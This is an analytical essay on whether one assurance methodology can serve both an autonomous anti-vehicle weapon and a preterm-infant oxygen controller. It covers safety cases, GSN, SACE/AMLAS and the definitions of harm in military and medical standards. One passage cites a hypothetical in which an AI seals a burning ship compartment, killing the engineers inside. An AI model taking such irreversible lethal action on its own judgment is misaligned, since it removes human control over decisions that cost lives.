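# Can one assurance methodology serve both military and pediatric-care autonomous systems?

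## Assurance, and the two kinds of system compared

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Porter, Habli and colleagues note in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) that engineers most often do this for safety, and that in defense, aviation and healthcare the results tend to inform the decision to approve a system for use.

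Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British defense ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes confidence in a system from a guarantee. The primer bases confidence partly on how a team built the system and partly on tests of the finished product. It also calls for engineers to look for evidence against the system, and suggests that a team that finds none may not have looked hard enough. With too little assurance, people may use an unsafe system too soon or hold back a useful one for too long.

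An organization's assurance methodology sets the form of the argument, the steps of the process, the properties to show, the thresholds at which a remaining risk counts as tolerable, and the rules about evidence. Much of this seems transferable between the two kinds of system, since sensors fail and operators misread screens in both armored brigades and hospitals, and several groups offer frameworks for use in any sector. The doubt arises because a weapon exists to harm somebody and a child's medical device exists to prevent harm, so a methodology that serves both has to allow for opposite ideas of a good outcome.

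### The two running examples

The comparison uses two imaginary systems, but most of their details come from real rules and clinical research.

The first system is a weapon that, once a soldier activates it, searches a set area for military vehicles and tries to destroy any it finds. Suppose it flies, carries a camera and an infrared sensor, compares their images with stored pictures of tanks and trucks, and dives at any vehicle that matches. It affects the vehicles' crews, civilians who live or drive nearby, friendly troops in the area, and the commander who has to answer for the result.

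In the United States, the governing directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under its definitions, this weapon is autonomous because no operator has to intervene between activation and attack. It would be semi-autonomous if the soldier had selected a particular formation of tanks beforehand, but selecting a class of vehicle is not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the policy still requires a person to assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act by itself.

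Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, these officials verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise break off or request an operator's input. Lawyers review it against the law of war. Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, such as a supervised gun that shoots down missiles heading for an occupied base, but a weapon that searches for vehicles to attack is not.

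A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks a rapid update could pose to US service members, allies and partners, and asked how the department would mitigate them if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and nongovernmental organizations want lethal autonomous weapons to be regulated internationally or banned.

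The second system adjusts the oxygen that a preterm infant breathes. A sensor on the skin estimates blood oxygen saturation (SpO2), the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen. The controller compares SpO2 with a target range that the staff have set. It then uses the ventilator to raise or lower FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the gas the infant breathes, which is 0.21 in room air. The system is meant to protect the infant from both too little oxygen and too much.

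*Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen*, a trial protocol by Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues (2019), describes the risks of too little and too much oxygen in preterm infants. About 25,000 infants a year in Europe are born before 28 completed weeks of pregnancy. Most of them need extra oxygen, and their breathing often pauses. Studies link periods of low oxygen to death, disability and necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease. Excess oxygen can damage the retina and probably the lungs. Without a controller, nurses and doctors adjust the fraction of inspired oxygen (FiO2) by hand, and units often lack the staff to do it as frequently as the infant needs.

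The infant is most affected but has no say. Parents decide on the child's behalf, and nurses get some of their time back. The system and the weapon are also approved by different bodies. The ventilators in the trial carry the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union. Each hospital must record a target range within 87–95%. Because the trial is research, ethics committees must approve each site's participation and parents must consent in writing. The German regulator classed it as a drug trial, with oxygen as the drug. Staff can overrule the controller, and Maiwald and colleagues ask them to change its settings or pause it if it makes the oxygen level swing.

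Neither example represents its whole sector. Armed forces also buy ventilators and infusion pumps, and the Department of Defense's directive does not cover unarmed platforms or anything else that is not a weapon. Some hospitals have robots that carry linen and medicines, which can knock somebody over but play no part in treatment. A military ventilator has far more in common with a civilian one than with a weapon. The comparison is therefore between two purposes, doing deliberate harm within limits and caring for a patient who cannot protect herself.

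### Properties, verification and validation

A property is a statement about a system's behavior that somebody can show to be true or false. "The controller is good for infants" is too loose to be one. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, use an example that does qualify: whenever the system reaches an alarm state, it eventually reaches a safe state. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, this becomes

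G(Alarm ⟹ F(Safe))

where G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or some later one". A program called a model checker can then search through the states that a model of the system can reach, looking for a run that breaks the rule.

That search is a form of verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification describes what is needed. Dstl phrases the two checks as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?"

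Because the formula contains no deadline, a system can pass one check and fail the other. An oxygen controller that sounded an alarm and restored a safe state an hour later would satisfy the formula. Yet Maiwald and colleagues cite evidence linking late deaths and disability to low-oxygen episodes, particularly those longer than 60 seconds. Further model checking would never reveal the fault, because it takes the formula as given. Someone who knows about infants has to read the formula and point out the missing deadline.

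A deadline would fix the formula, but other validation problems are harder. Engineers can verify from a log that the controller keeps SpO2 within a specified range, but this doesn't show which range to specify. In pooled trials that Maiwald and colleagues cite, severe bowel disease was less common and retinal disease more common among infants assigned to 91–95% than among those assigned to 85–89%, so choosing a range means trading one harm against another. SpO2 is also a proxy, measured in place of the outcomes that matter. When the protocol appeared, short-term studies had found that controllers improved this measure, but nobody yet knew whether they helped more children survive or keep their sight.

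The weapon has the same gap. Its makers can verify that the software recognizes a certain model of truck in a set of test images. Validation must address whether the commander may lawfully attack a truck of that model, since armies sell old trucks to farmers. Autonomy tends to make this harder. Dstl describes traditional engineering as a process that turns a clear statement of intent into precise low-level requirements that a team can test. With AI, the high-level requirements are often vague and only indirectly linked to the detailed design choices.

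### Assurance cases and Goal Structuring Notation

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. When the claim is that the system is safe, engineers call it a safety case. Accidents helped spread the practice. Porter and colleagues recount how Britain's offshore industry formally adopted safety cases after the public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

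Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The rules are in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Here is a small made-up argument for the oxygen controller, with two goals and one each of four other kinds of box:

- Goal 1: The controller is acceptably safe for ventilated infants born before 28 weeks.
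- Context: A staffed neonatal intensive care unit with a written SpO2 target range.
- Strategy: Argument over each identified hazard.
- Assumption: The team has identified all credible hazards.
- Goal 2: If the sensor signal drops out, the controller holds FiO2 steady and sounds an alarm within ten seconds.
- Evidence: Results of bench tests with the sensor disconnected.

A goal is a claim. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* calls for each goal to be a single unambiguous statement that is either true or false. The strategy describes the reasoning that connects Goal 1 to the goals below it. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A full case would have a goal for every hazard, but this one includes only the lost signal. Evidence, which GSN users call a "solution", sits at the bottom and is not itself a claim.

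Context limits where the claim holds, and it applies to everything beneath that claim. If a hospital moves the controller into an ambulance, the argument no longer covers it. An assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported. The argument here depends heavily on its assumption, because if nobody thought of a loose sensor that reads too high, no box deals with it. GSN has a sixth kind of box, the justification, which explains why a goal or strategy is acceptable.

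According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the notation lays out an argument's reasoning so that a reader can challenge it, but does not establish that the argument is true. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) reports that the meaning of the diagrams is still largely informal, including how to combine several pieces of support or treat conflicting evidence.

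The same boxes can be used for the weapon with different text. Goal 1 becomes "The weapon attacks only military vehicles inside the set area and period", and the context names the theater and the rules of engagement. Goal 2 might read "If the weapon loses its position fix, it breaks off the attack", with flight trials under jamming as evidence. The strategy and the assumption can keep their wording, although "hazard" now covers very different things.

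A standard teaching example is even more generic. Its top goal is "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", and it appears in both Burr and Leslie's *Ethical Assurance* (2021) and *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026). A reader can follow the whole tree without learning what the system controls. That information belongs in two context boxes beside the top goal, one for the system's operating role and one for its definition.

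### Expressing a property and choosing it

This generality makes a shared methodology plausible but also worrying. The usual procedure for building a case has six steps. Burr and Leslie list the first as identifying the goals, and the other five apply to whatever goals the team starts with.

Those goals need not be about safety. Porter and colleagues put ethical acceptability at the top of the tree, with goals beneath it for justice, benefit, the avoidance of unjustified harm, and respect for human autonomy, and try the pattern on an imagined robot taxi service. Their test is that none of the people affected could reasonably object to the system's use. Parents could apply that test to the oxygen controller. The crew of a truck under attack would object, and whether their objection was reasonable would be a question for the law of war, which a neonatal ward does not have to consider. Burr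 and Leslie also want affected people to take part in the deliberation, but an army is unlikely to include the enemy.

Whether one methodology can serve both sectors depends on two questions. The first is whether a shared framework can express the right properties for each sector in a form that somebody can check. Researchers can go a long way towards answering this at a desk, by writing the properties down and seeing what gets lost. The second is whether the people who use the framework will choose those properties when a general list of trustworthiness properties, such as reliability, fairness and transparency, is already available. That depends on what engineers, buyers and regulators write as the top-level claim when they are short of time. Even if the framework can express the right properties, nothing in the notation stops them from writing "The weapon is reliable" and building the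 rest of the case on that.

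## The case for a shared methodology

A methodology has five layers: argument form, process steps, properties, acceptance criteria (the thresholds for tolerable risk) and rules of evidence (such as whether a simulation can replace a trial). It makes sense to ask separately whether two sectors can share each layer, because they could use the same notation for their arguments and still disagree about everything in them.

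### The argument for sharing

The case for sharing all five rests on two premises. The first is that teams in every sector justify confidence the same way, by stating a claim, looking for ways it could be false, and collecting evidence. The second is that anything specific to a sector can enter the argument as context or as a parameter. If both premises hold, one methodology is enough for military and pediatric-care systems.

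In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) call for consensus because they expect localized regulations to add cost and complexity for developers and regulators without making innovation more responsible.

Practice in several fields supports the premise about justified confidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists aerospace, rail, defense and nuclear power among the fields that use safety cases, and notes that some medical-device standards require them. A witness similarly told a UK Parliament committee that every system that combines software with physical action has a purpose and a legal framework, and that a weapon stands out for its potential to destroy and for how quickly it may have to decide.

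Past performance can be less reliable evidence when an enemy adapts to the system. Doctors can use results from a thousand infants to help predict how the controller will perform on the next one, because infants' lungs don't change to defeat it. An army that learns how the weapon recognizes trucks will repaint its own or park them among civilian ones, so last year's hit rate may be a poor guide to this year's. The same general logic of claims and evidence still applies to both systems, but a rule about how much past performance should count does not transfer so easily.

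It is hard to judge in the abstract whether the other differences can be treated as differences in context, so it helps to take one general process and try to fill it in for both a military system and a pediatric-care system.

### One process, two systems

The process comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages, each with a GSN pattern for the team to fill in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a companion method for any part that learns its behavior from data. SACE supplements a normal safety process, and teams go back to earlier stages as they learn more.

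The team starts with the operating context, which covers what the system does by itself, where it may do so, and which situations it will meet there. The earlier descriptions of the two examples supply most of this, placing the controller in a staffed ward and limiting the weapon to a set area and period. Hawkins and colleagues warn against describing the setting too coarsely. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they recommend separate entries for children and adults instead of one for "people". Likewise, an entry for "infants" would not distinguish birth at 24 weeks from birth at 32, and one for "trucks" would not distinguish those that armies have sold to farmers.

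Next the team looks for hazardous scenarios. It takes each decision that the system makes, compares the real situation with the system's reading of it, and works out what would follow from each option. Here are some of the rows for the two examples:

| System | Real situation | System's reading | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | SpO2 too low | Too low | Hold FiO2 | Low oxygen continues |
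| Controller | SpO2 too low | In range | Hold FiO2 | Low oxygen continues, with no alarm |
| Controller | SpO2 in range | Too low | Raise FiO2 | Too much oxygen |
| Weapon | Farmer's truck | Military truck | Attack | Civilian deaths |
| Weapon | Military truck | No match | Keep searching | The truck may go on to threaten friendly troops |
| Weapon | Military truck | Military truck | Attack | Crew killed, as intended |

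An engineer can mark most of these rows as hazardous without asking anyone. In the last row, however, the deaths are the purpose of the system. The table can record whether that row is hazardous, but somebody must first decide whose injuries count.

The table also shows a difference in what a safety case covers. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a medical device can do harm by deciding not to increase a drug dose. An oxygen controller that never adjusted anything would therefore be unsafe. A weapon that broke off every attack would be useless, but it could still have an excellent safety case, at least if the team left out harm to friendly troops. So a safety case covers most of what parents want to know about the controller, but leaves out much of what a commander wants to know about the weapon.

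In the third stage, the team writes a safe operating concept, which contains the system's main safety requirements. The guidance offers sentence templates for these requirements, such as "If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response]". The responses given earlier for a lost SpO2 signal and a lost position fix both fit this template. The team can also define a reduced domain for use after a fault. In one of York's examples, an insulin pump that loses contact with the patient's records is not allowed to change the dose until the link returns or a clinician steps in. A weapon whose infrared sensor fails might continue operating only in daylight.

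The operating concept also needs a definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins and colleagues treat as a legal and ethical judgment from outside their process. They illustrate the difficulty with self-driving cars. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether such a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as one who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver, and no option won a majority. For the controller, the natural comparison is a nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand. The right comparison for the weapon is less clear, because one alternative to using it is not attacking at all.

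The team then breaks each requirement down into requirements on parts of the system. "Attack only military vehicles inside the set area" becomes requirements on navigation, image recognition and the mechanism that arms the warhead. "Keep SpO2 in the target range" becomes requirements on the sensor, the software and the ventilator's gas supply. At every level, somebody has to check that meeting all the detailed requirements would fulfill the intent of the general one.

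The design stage deals largely with tolerating faults and unexpected conditions. Redundant components help only if they differ, since identical ones fail on the same inputs. Two sensors of the same model on an infant's cold feet may both lose the signal. The weapon's camera and infrared sensor differ more, but if both rely on the same library of stored images, an error in the library can make both fail.

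The team then works upward from the parts and asks how each might fail. Engineers often use guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other than" as prompts, and the York guidance suggests adding "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. A loose sensor produces this kind of error if it shows 93% when the infant's true saturation is 80%. A decoy tank can cause the same kind of error, although someone built it for that purpose.

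Systems also stray outside the conditions their makers planned for. The team must show that the system recognizes the boundary of those conditions, crosses it safely and then follows a minimum-risk strategy. The controller can hold FiO2 constant and call a nurse, but the handover takes time. Hawkins and colleagues mention findings that drivers needed around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking over. The weapon may have no radio link and nobody aboard, so it needs a strategy it can carry out alone, such as crashing on empty ground, and a way to tell which ground is empty. The team must also record which risks stakeholders accept. According to the guidance, those who accept a risk are often not those who bear it. Parents can refuse consent for an infant, but nobody asks drivers on a road near the front whether they accept the risk from the weapon.

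The last step is verification, by testing, simulation, mathematical proof or a combination of these. Nobody may deprive an infant of oxygen to test the controller, or fly the weapon at a road full of civilians, so both teams depend on simulation and must justify the claim that it resembles real conditions. A proof covers every state of a model, but the team must still justify the claim that the model resembles the real system.

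For parts that use machine learning, the engineers switch to AMLAS. The weapon's image recognition is an obvious candidate. The oxygen controller may not need any machine learning, but suppose its makers add a learned model that flags unreliable SpO2 readings. The six stages would run like this:

1. Define the part's role in the system. One model labels vehicles, and the other labels readings.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into measurable ones, such as a maximum share of civilian trucks labeled as military, or of false readings that the model may miss.
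3. Check the data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The weapon's team needs pictures of muddy and damaged vehicles and of civilian lookalikes. The hospital team needs recordings from the smallest infants and from all skin tones, because the sensor works by shining light through the skin.
4. Train the model and show that it meets the requirements.
5. Test it independently on difficult data that the developers did not use.
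6. Confirm that the results still hold on the real hardware, inside the complete system.

Safety claims hold only in their stated context, and Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. The blanks in the patterns are meant to reduce that danger.

The argument form and the process steps are almost the same in both sectors, and an engineer from the hospital project could find her way around the weapon's file. The properties share sentence templates but hardly any content. The acceptance criteria never came from the process, and McDermid and colleagues concede that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed". The premise that sector differences can go in as context is therefore true, but it proves less than it seems to, because most of the work is in deciding what "sufficiently safe" means in each sector, and the methodology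 leaves that blank.

### Use in hospitals and armed forces

McDermid and colleagues report that AMLAS has been used more widely than SACE. Their examples are satellite software that detects wildfires, an emergency braking system that an independent team assured, and clinical decision support.

The clinical example is the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, record that the project also helped to establish general regulatory requirements for such software. McDermid and colleagues also use sepsis research to show how a safety requirement can shape machine learning. When a model learns from rewards, its developers have to build the requirement into the reward function. But a doctor can ignore the AI Clinician's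 advice, so its safety case is easier to make than one for a controller that changes an infant's oxygen by itself.

Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 demonstration projects that York's program supported. Seven were in health and social care, four in the automotive sector and three in shipping, and none is listed under defense. Only one of the 22, on AI in ambulance response, used a method for studying the wider work setting, with observations and interviews. This is a problem for the case for sharing a methodology. If context is supposed to account for everything that differs between sectors, teams have to study it, and most of these teams didn't do so systematically.

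Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported guidance for defense, though guidance falls short of a finished safety case for a weapon. A Cranfield University project, scheduled from June 2022 to June 2026 with tuition funding from the Royal Navy, is more directly relevant. The navy currently gives separate assurances that equipment is "safe to operate" and that trained people "operate safely". Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, explain the division with a handgun: certificates cover the gun, and training covers the soldier's judgment about when to fire. If software makes that judgment, neither covers it. They propose a third status, "safe to operate itself safely".

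*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes the proposal in more detail. It arranges assurance in layers, from single computations up to the system's social and political effects. Early in the life cycle, the navy would decide whether the system needs autonomy at all. A system that passes would get interim accreditation, and full accreditation only after a record of safe performance. The researchers compared methods from medical technology, space, cars and other fields, so one sector can clearly draw on ideas from another. But the model was still hypothetical, and interviews to validate it were under way. The researchers also considered widespread procurement of autonomous systems unviable for the time being.

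Some of what the paper describes has no equivalent on a neonatal ward. Senior officers called duty holders may approve departures from safety rules for military gain. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an AI seals a burning compartment with engineers inside, killing them to save the ship. The navy might be able to defend that decision in court, but a hospital could not defend a device that killed one infant to protect the rest of the ward.

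### The US Defense Department's framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a broader claim than safety, requiring the team to show that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A weapon that always breaks off its attack would not meet this requirement, because it would fail to achieve its intended outcome. The researchers come from the US Defense Department's AI office, the nonprofit MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, and they want one process for a wide range of defense applications.

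The process has three phases. In "prepare for assurance", the team describes the need and the system, divides the top-level claim into smaller ones, and agrees on who will review the evidence and how. In "establish assurance", it runs assessments, fixes the problems they reveal, and repeats this until the stakeholders accept the case. In "maintain assurance", it monitors the system in service, investigates incidents, and reassesses after major changes. The oxygen controller could go through all three. Its team would specify which wards and infants it was meant for, test it on the bench and in a trial, and reassess it if the hospital bought a different sensor.

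Kapusta and colleagues cite ISO 14971 on risk management for medical devices, BS/AAMI 34971 on applying it to machine learning, and IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1 on health software. They also cite MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. So a defense office has already drawn on medical standards for a framework that could also cover weapons.

It borrowed mostly procedure. The framework contains no criteria for how well a particular system must perform or how much risk it may carry. It also leaves developers to choose risk-assessment methods and assign roles, which they should do in consultation with their own organization. Kapusta and colleagues say this openness is deliberate because it lets teams combine many standards, but they acknowledge that practical use will require more detail.

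The strongest argument for a unified process concerns divisions between offices within the defense department more than differences between sectors. A safety board may confirm that a robotic weapon's mechanical parts are reliable, while security testers look for familiar software flaws. Neither group checks whether a doctored image could make the weapon move dangerously. A shared assurance argument would help expose that gap. This is a good reason for everyone working on the weapon to use one methodology, but a much weaker reason to use the same one in a neonatal ward.

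### The precedent of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an earlier attempt at a general standard. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, and higher levels require a lower rate of dangerous failure and a stricter development process.

Several sectors wrote their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and IEC 61513 for nuclear power. Railways and road vehicles have adaptations too. The car industry's ISO 26262 replaced the four levels with its own scale, which takes into account whether the driver could still avoid the accident. That makes sense for cars, but a preterm infant on a ventilator can't intervene as a driver can.

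Civil aviation, medical devices and the US military did not base their standards on IEC 61508, largely because aviation's software guidance and the first MIL-STD-882 are older than it. For medical devices, the reason is probably more fundamental. IEC 61508 suits equipment that a protective function can make safe by stopping it, such as an industrial press, but stopping a ventilator may kill the patient. Manufacturers also have to weigh a treatment's risk against its benefit, and ISO 14971 provides for that.

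The sectors that adapted the general standard had broadly the same idea of a good outcome, in which the machine stops and nobody gets hurt. Neither running example fits this well, because the infant needs the machine to keep working, and a weapon that stops in flight may end up on the ground as an unexploded bomb. Sectors can still borrow methods from each other even where whole standards don't transfer. York's process, for instance, borrows from an aviation guideline, ARP 4754A.

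### What "appropriate" leaves open

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) lists assurance objectives for autonomous systems in any sector, grouped into three levels. The computation level covers individual calculations, such as matching an image or calculating the next FiO2. The architecture level includes the checks around each computation, such as a test for implausible SpO2 readings. The platform level covers the whole product, such as the weapon, or the controller with its sensor and ventilator.

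Some objectives transfer very well. For example, the system should tolerate inputs unlike those in its training, which matters as much when the input is an unfamiliar vehicle as when it is an unusual heartbeat. Other objectives leave most of their content for each team to define. Both teams could meet the objective "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined" with definitions that have nothing in common.

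The main objection to guidance for all sectors is that it relies on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", which only have meaning once users supply their own values. McDermid and colleagues complain that general frameworks, including the SCSC's, mostly lack objective criteria for checking compliance.

The SCSC replies that it chose the wording deliberately, to keep the guidance widely applicable. Users must describe and justify how they have interpreted such words in their own setting. The SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps both the words and the explanation.

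The reply is reasonable up to a point. No single number for "appropriate" test data could suit both a truck detector and an oxygen sensor, and a falsely precise number would be worse than no number. A written justification also gives critics something to challenge. But it protects people only if a reader can reject a bad one. Judging the infants' data takes someone who knows preterm lungs, and judging the weapon's data takes a lawyer and someone who knows the local traffic. A general assurance engineer can confirm that a justification exists, but not that it is right.

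There is little experience to show how often this goes wrong. By 2022 the SCSC had applied its objectives in several projects, but it did not yet consider them "proven through use" and said their justification was more theoretical than practical. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), a set of supporting comparisons, matches the objectives with those in other draft documents or explains the omissions. Agreement among general documents is some reassurance that engineers haven't forgotten a common technical problem, but it is weak evidence that a team will fill in the blanks well. The weapon's developers could define acceptably safe behavior as behavior that endangers no friendly troops, and nothing in the objective's wording would show that they had left out the civilians on the road.

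## What counts as harm, and to whom

Engineers usually take their definition of harm from the standard that a contract or regulator requires, so whether the weapon's developers may ignore the civilians on the road depends partly on which standard they follow. The military and medical standards define harm differently, and a recent Pentagon framework that draws on both has a third definition.

### Three definitions of harm

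The main military text is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a mishap as "an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" with such results. This wording dates from 2012, and the current edition is the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

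The word "unintentional" excludes the weapon's main effect from the analysis. If the weapon finds a military truck and kills the crew, it has worked as intended, so no mishap has occurred and there is no risk to estimate. This suits a standard meant to protect people and property from accidents while the armed forces carry out their missions. The standard also requires engineers to try to eliminate each hazard before they turn to guards, warnings or training. Without the exclusion, they would have to try to remove the weapon's ability to destroy the truck, which would make it useless.

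Civilians count, because the team has to consider effects on the public as well as on military personnel. A team that followed the standard could not define safe behavior as sparing only friendly troops. But the severity scale is crude. A single death or a loss of $10 million puts a mishap in the top category, so a strike on a crowded market would rank no higher than either.

Deaths that the commander foresees are harder to classify. Suppose the commander expects a strike on a tank to kill a farmer in the next field, and judges that the law permits it. Nobody is trying to kill the farmer, so his death is unintentional and meets the definition of a mishap. But a hazard has to lead to an unplanned event, and the strike is planned. One engineer could list the death as a risk while another left it to the lawyers, and both could cite the standard. A working group had identified 62 gaps in the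 standard by 2024, according to slides from the NDIA, a defense industry association, so a future edition might settle the question.

The drafters made an exception for the environment, where the harmful effects of planned events also count as mishaps. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a talk at an industry conference, Rodriguez (2012) said that this let environmental specialists use the same risk assessment method. Read literally, the exception makes it a mishap if fuel from the burning truck pollutes a stream, although the driver's death is not one. The drafters were probably thinking of test ranges and exhaust fumes. Still, the exception shows that a safety analysis can include planned effects if people choose to include them.

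ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), counts as harm any injury to people or damage to their health, and it includes damage to the environment and to property. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The definition does not depend on intention, and it covers patients, device operators and anyone else nearby. ISO confirmed the standard as current in March 2025.

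This definition is so broad that most of medicine would be unacceptable if judged on harm alone, since surgeons cut people open and many drugs have side effects. Manufacturers therefore weigh harm against benefit, which the standard defines as a positive effect on a person's health, patient management or public health. ISO acknowledges that people will weigh the two differently, and that a risk may seem worse if it is involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group. Both are true of the risks to a preterm infant.

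Neither definition works well in the other sector. ISO 14971 would never apply to the weapon, which has no medical purpose. If a team borrowed its method anyway, the crew's deaths would count as the most severe kind of harm, and they would become more likely as the weapon improved. The only health benefit to weigh against them would be to the people the truck might have threatened, so few weapons would pass.

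The military definition is ambiguous for the oxygen controller, as it was for the farmer. Suppose the controller keeps an infant's SpO2 at 91–95%, exactly as the staff asked, and the infant develops retinal disease, which was more common in that range than in the lower one. This is plainly harm under the ISO definition. Under the military standard, the injury is unintentional, but nothing unplanned has happened.

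Kapusta and colleagues, who wrote the Pentagon framework, define harm as "undesirable impact to individuals, property, environment, society, or mission outcomes". They took their definitions of hazard and mishap from the military standard and noted that they had replaced its list of harms with the single word "harm". They also dropped "unplanned" and "unintentional", which they did not note. As a result, the framework does not automatically exclude the deaths of the truck's crew.

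Whether those deaths are harm now depends on who finds them undesirable. The crew and their families certainly would, but the commander would not. Because harm includes damage to mission outcomes, he could count the crew's survival as the harm instead. Kapusta and colleagues don't specify whose view decides. They want the assurance documents to support the confidence of people who use the system, interact with it or are "subjected to" it. Taken literally, this includes the crew, though the department presumably doesn't intend that.

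The wider definition lets a team record a loss of privacy or a failed mission alongside a physical injury, whereas much of the older safety literature has no category for risks that don't injure people directly. But a team that adopts it should write down whose judgment of "undesirable" it is using, which the old list didn't require.

### The definitions applied to both systems

The table applies each definition to some events from the two examples. The ISO column uses only the standard's definition of harm, since the standard does not cover weapons.

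| Event | Mishap for the US Department of Defense? | Harm for ISO? | Harm for Kapusta and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon destroys a military truck and kills its crew | No | Yes | Depends on who judges |
| Weapon mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one and kills him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon hits a tank and, as the commander expected, kills a farmer nearby | Unclear | Yes | Yes, on most views |
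| Weapon overlooks a tank, which later kills friendly troops | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon overlooks a tank, which never fires | No | No | Yes, to the mission |
| Controller fails to raise FiO2, and low oxygen injures the infant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controller keeps to the set range, but the infant's retina suffers | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Three of these events involve a failure to act. The military standard covers such failures by counting a function as safety-critical if its "failure to operate" would directly cause a severe mishap. The controller's function of raising FiO2 clearly qualifies. The weapon's function of finding the tank qualifies less clearly, because no one is hurt until the enemy crew opens fire, and an engineer could reasonably say that the weapon did not directly cause those deaths.

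A failure to act usually does its damage through a chain of events, and medical risk analysis has a simple way to handle this. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* treats a missed detection as a hazardous situation, meaning that it exposes somebody to a hazard but may or may not injure them. The probability of harm is then

p1 × p2

where p1 is the probability of the missed detection and p2 is the probability that harm follows from it. Suppose the model that checks the controller's SpO2 readings misses one false reading in 100, and one miss in 20 leaves the infant short of oxygen for long enough to injure her. The probability of injury for each false reading is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

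The same multiplication works for the weapon, but the team would struggle to estimate the harm from a miss. Engineers can fly the weapon over a test range to estimate how often it overlooks a tank, but the harm that follows depends on what the enemy crew does next. It also depends on whose injuries the team counts, because a tank that escapes may endanger friendly soldiers while its own crew survives.

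### Legal review of new weapons

Lawyers examine part of what the military safety analysis leaves out. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

In its fact sheet *Legal Review of New Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross says reviewers should first check whether a specific ban covers the weapon, such as those on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. If none does, they should consider whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting damage to the environment, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. If no existing rule covers the weapon, they should consider the principles of humanity and the public conscience.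 Reviewers have to examine the weapon's expected use as well as its design, since its effects depend on both.

The rule against unnecessary suffering brings the crew back into the analysis because it protects enemy soldiers, whose intended deaths the safety engineers ignore. Reviewers would have to reject a warhead designed to wound people with plastic fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because of what it would do to the crew, but they could approve an ordinary explosive that killed the same people. The law limits how a soldier may be killed, but reviewers do not treat each death as a harm that the designers should minimize.

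The review also protects civilians, but mainly by considering whether the weapon can be used lawfully at all. Whether a particular strike is lawful depends on facts that nobody knows until the day it happens. Reviewers can deal with some of this uncertainty by approving the weapon with restrictions, for instance only for areas that civilians have left. An assurance team could copy such a restriction into a context box.

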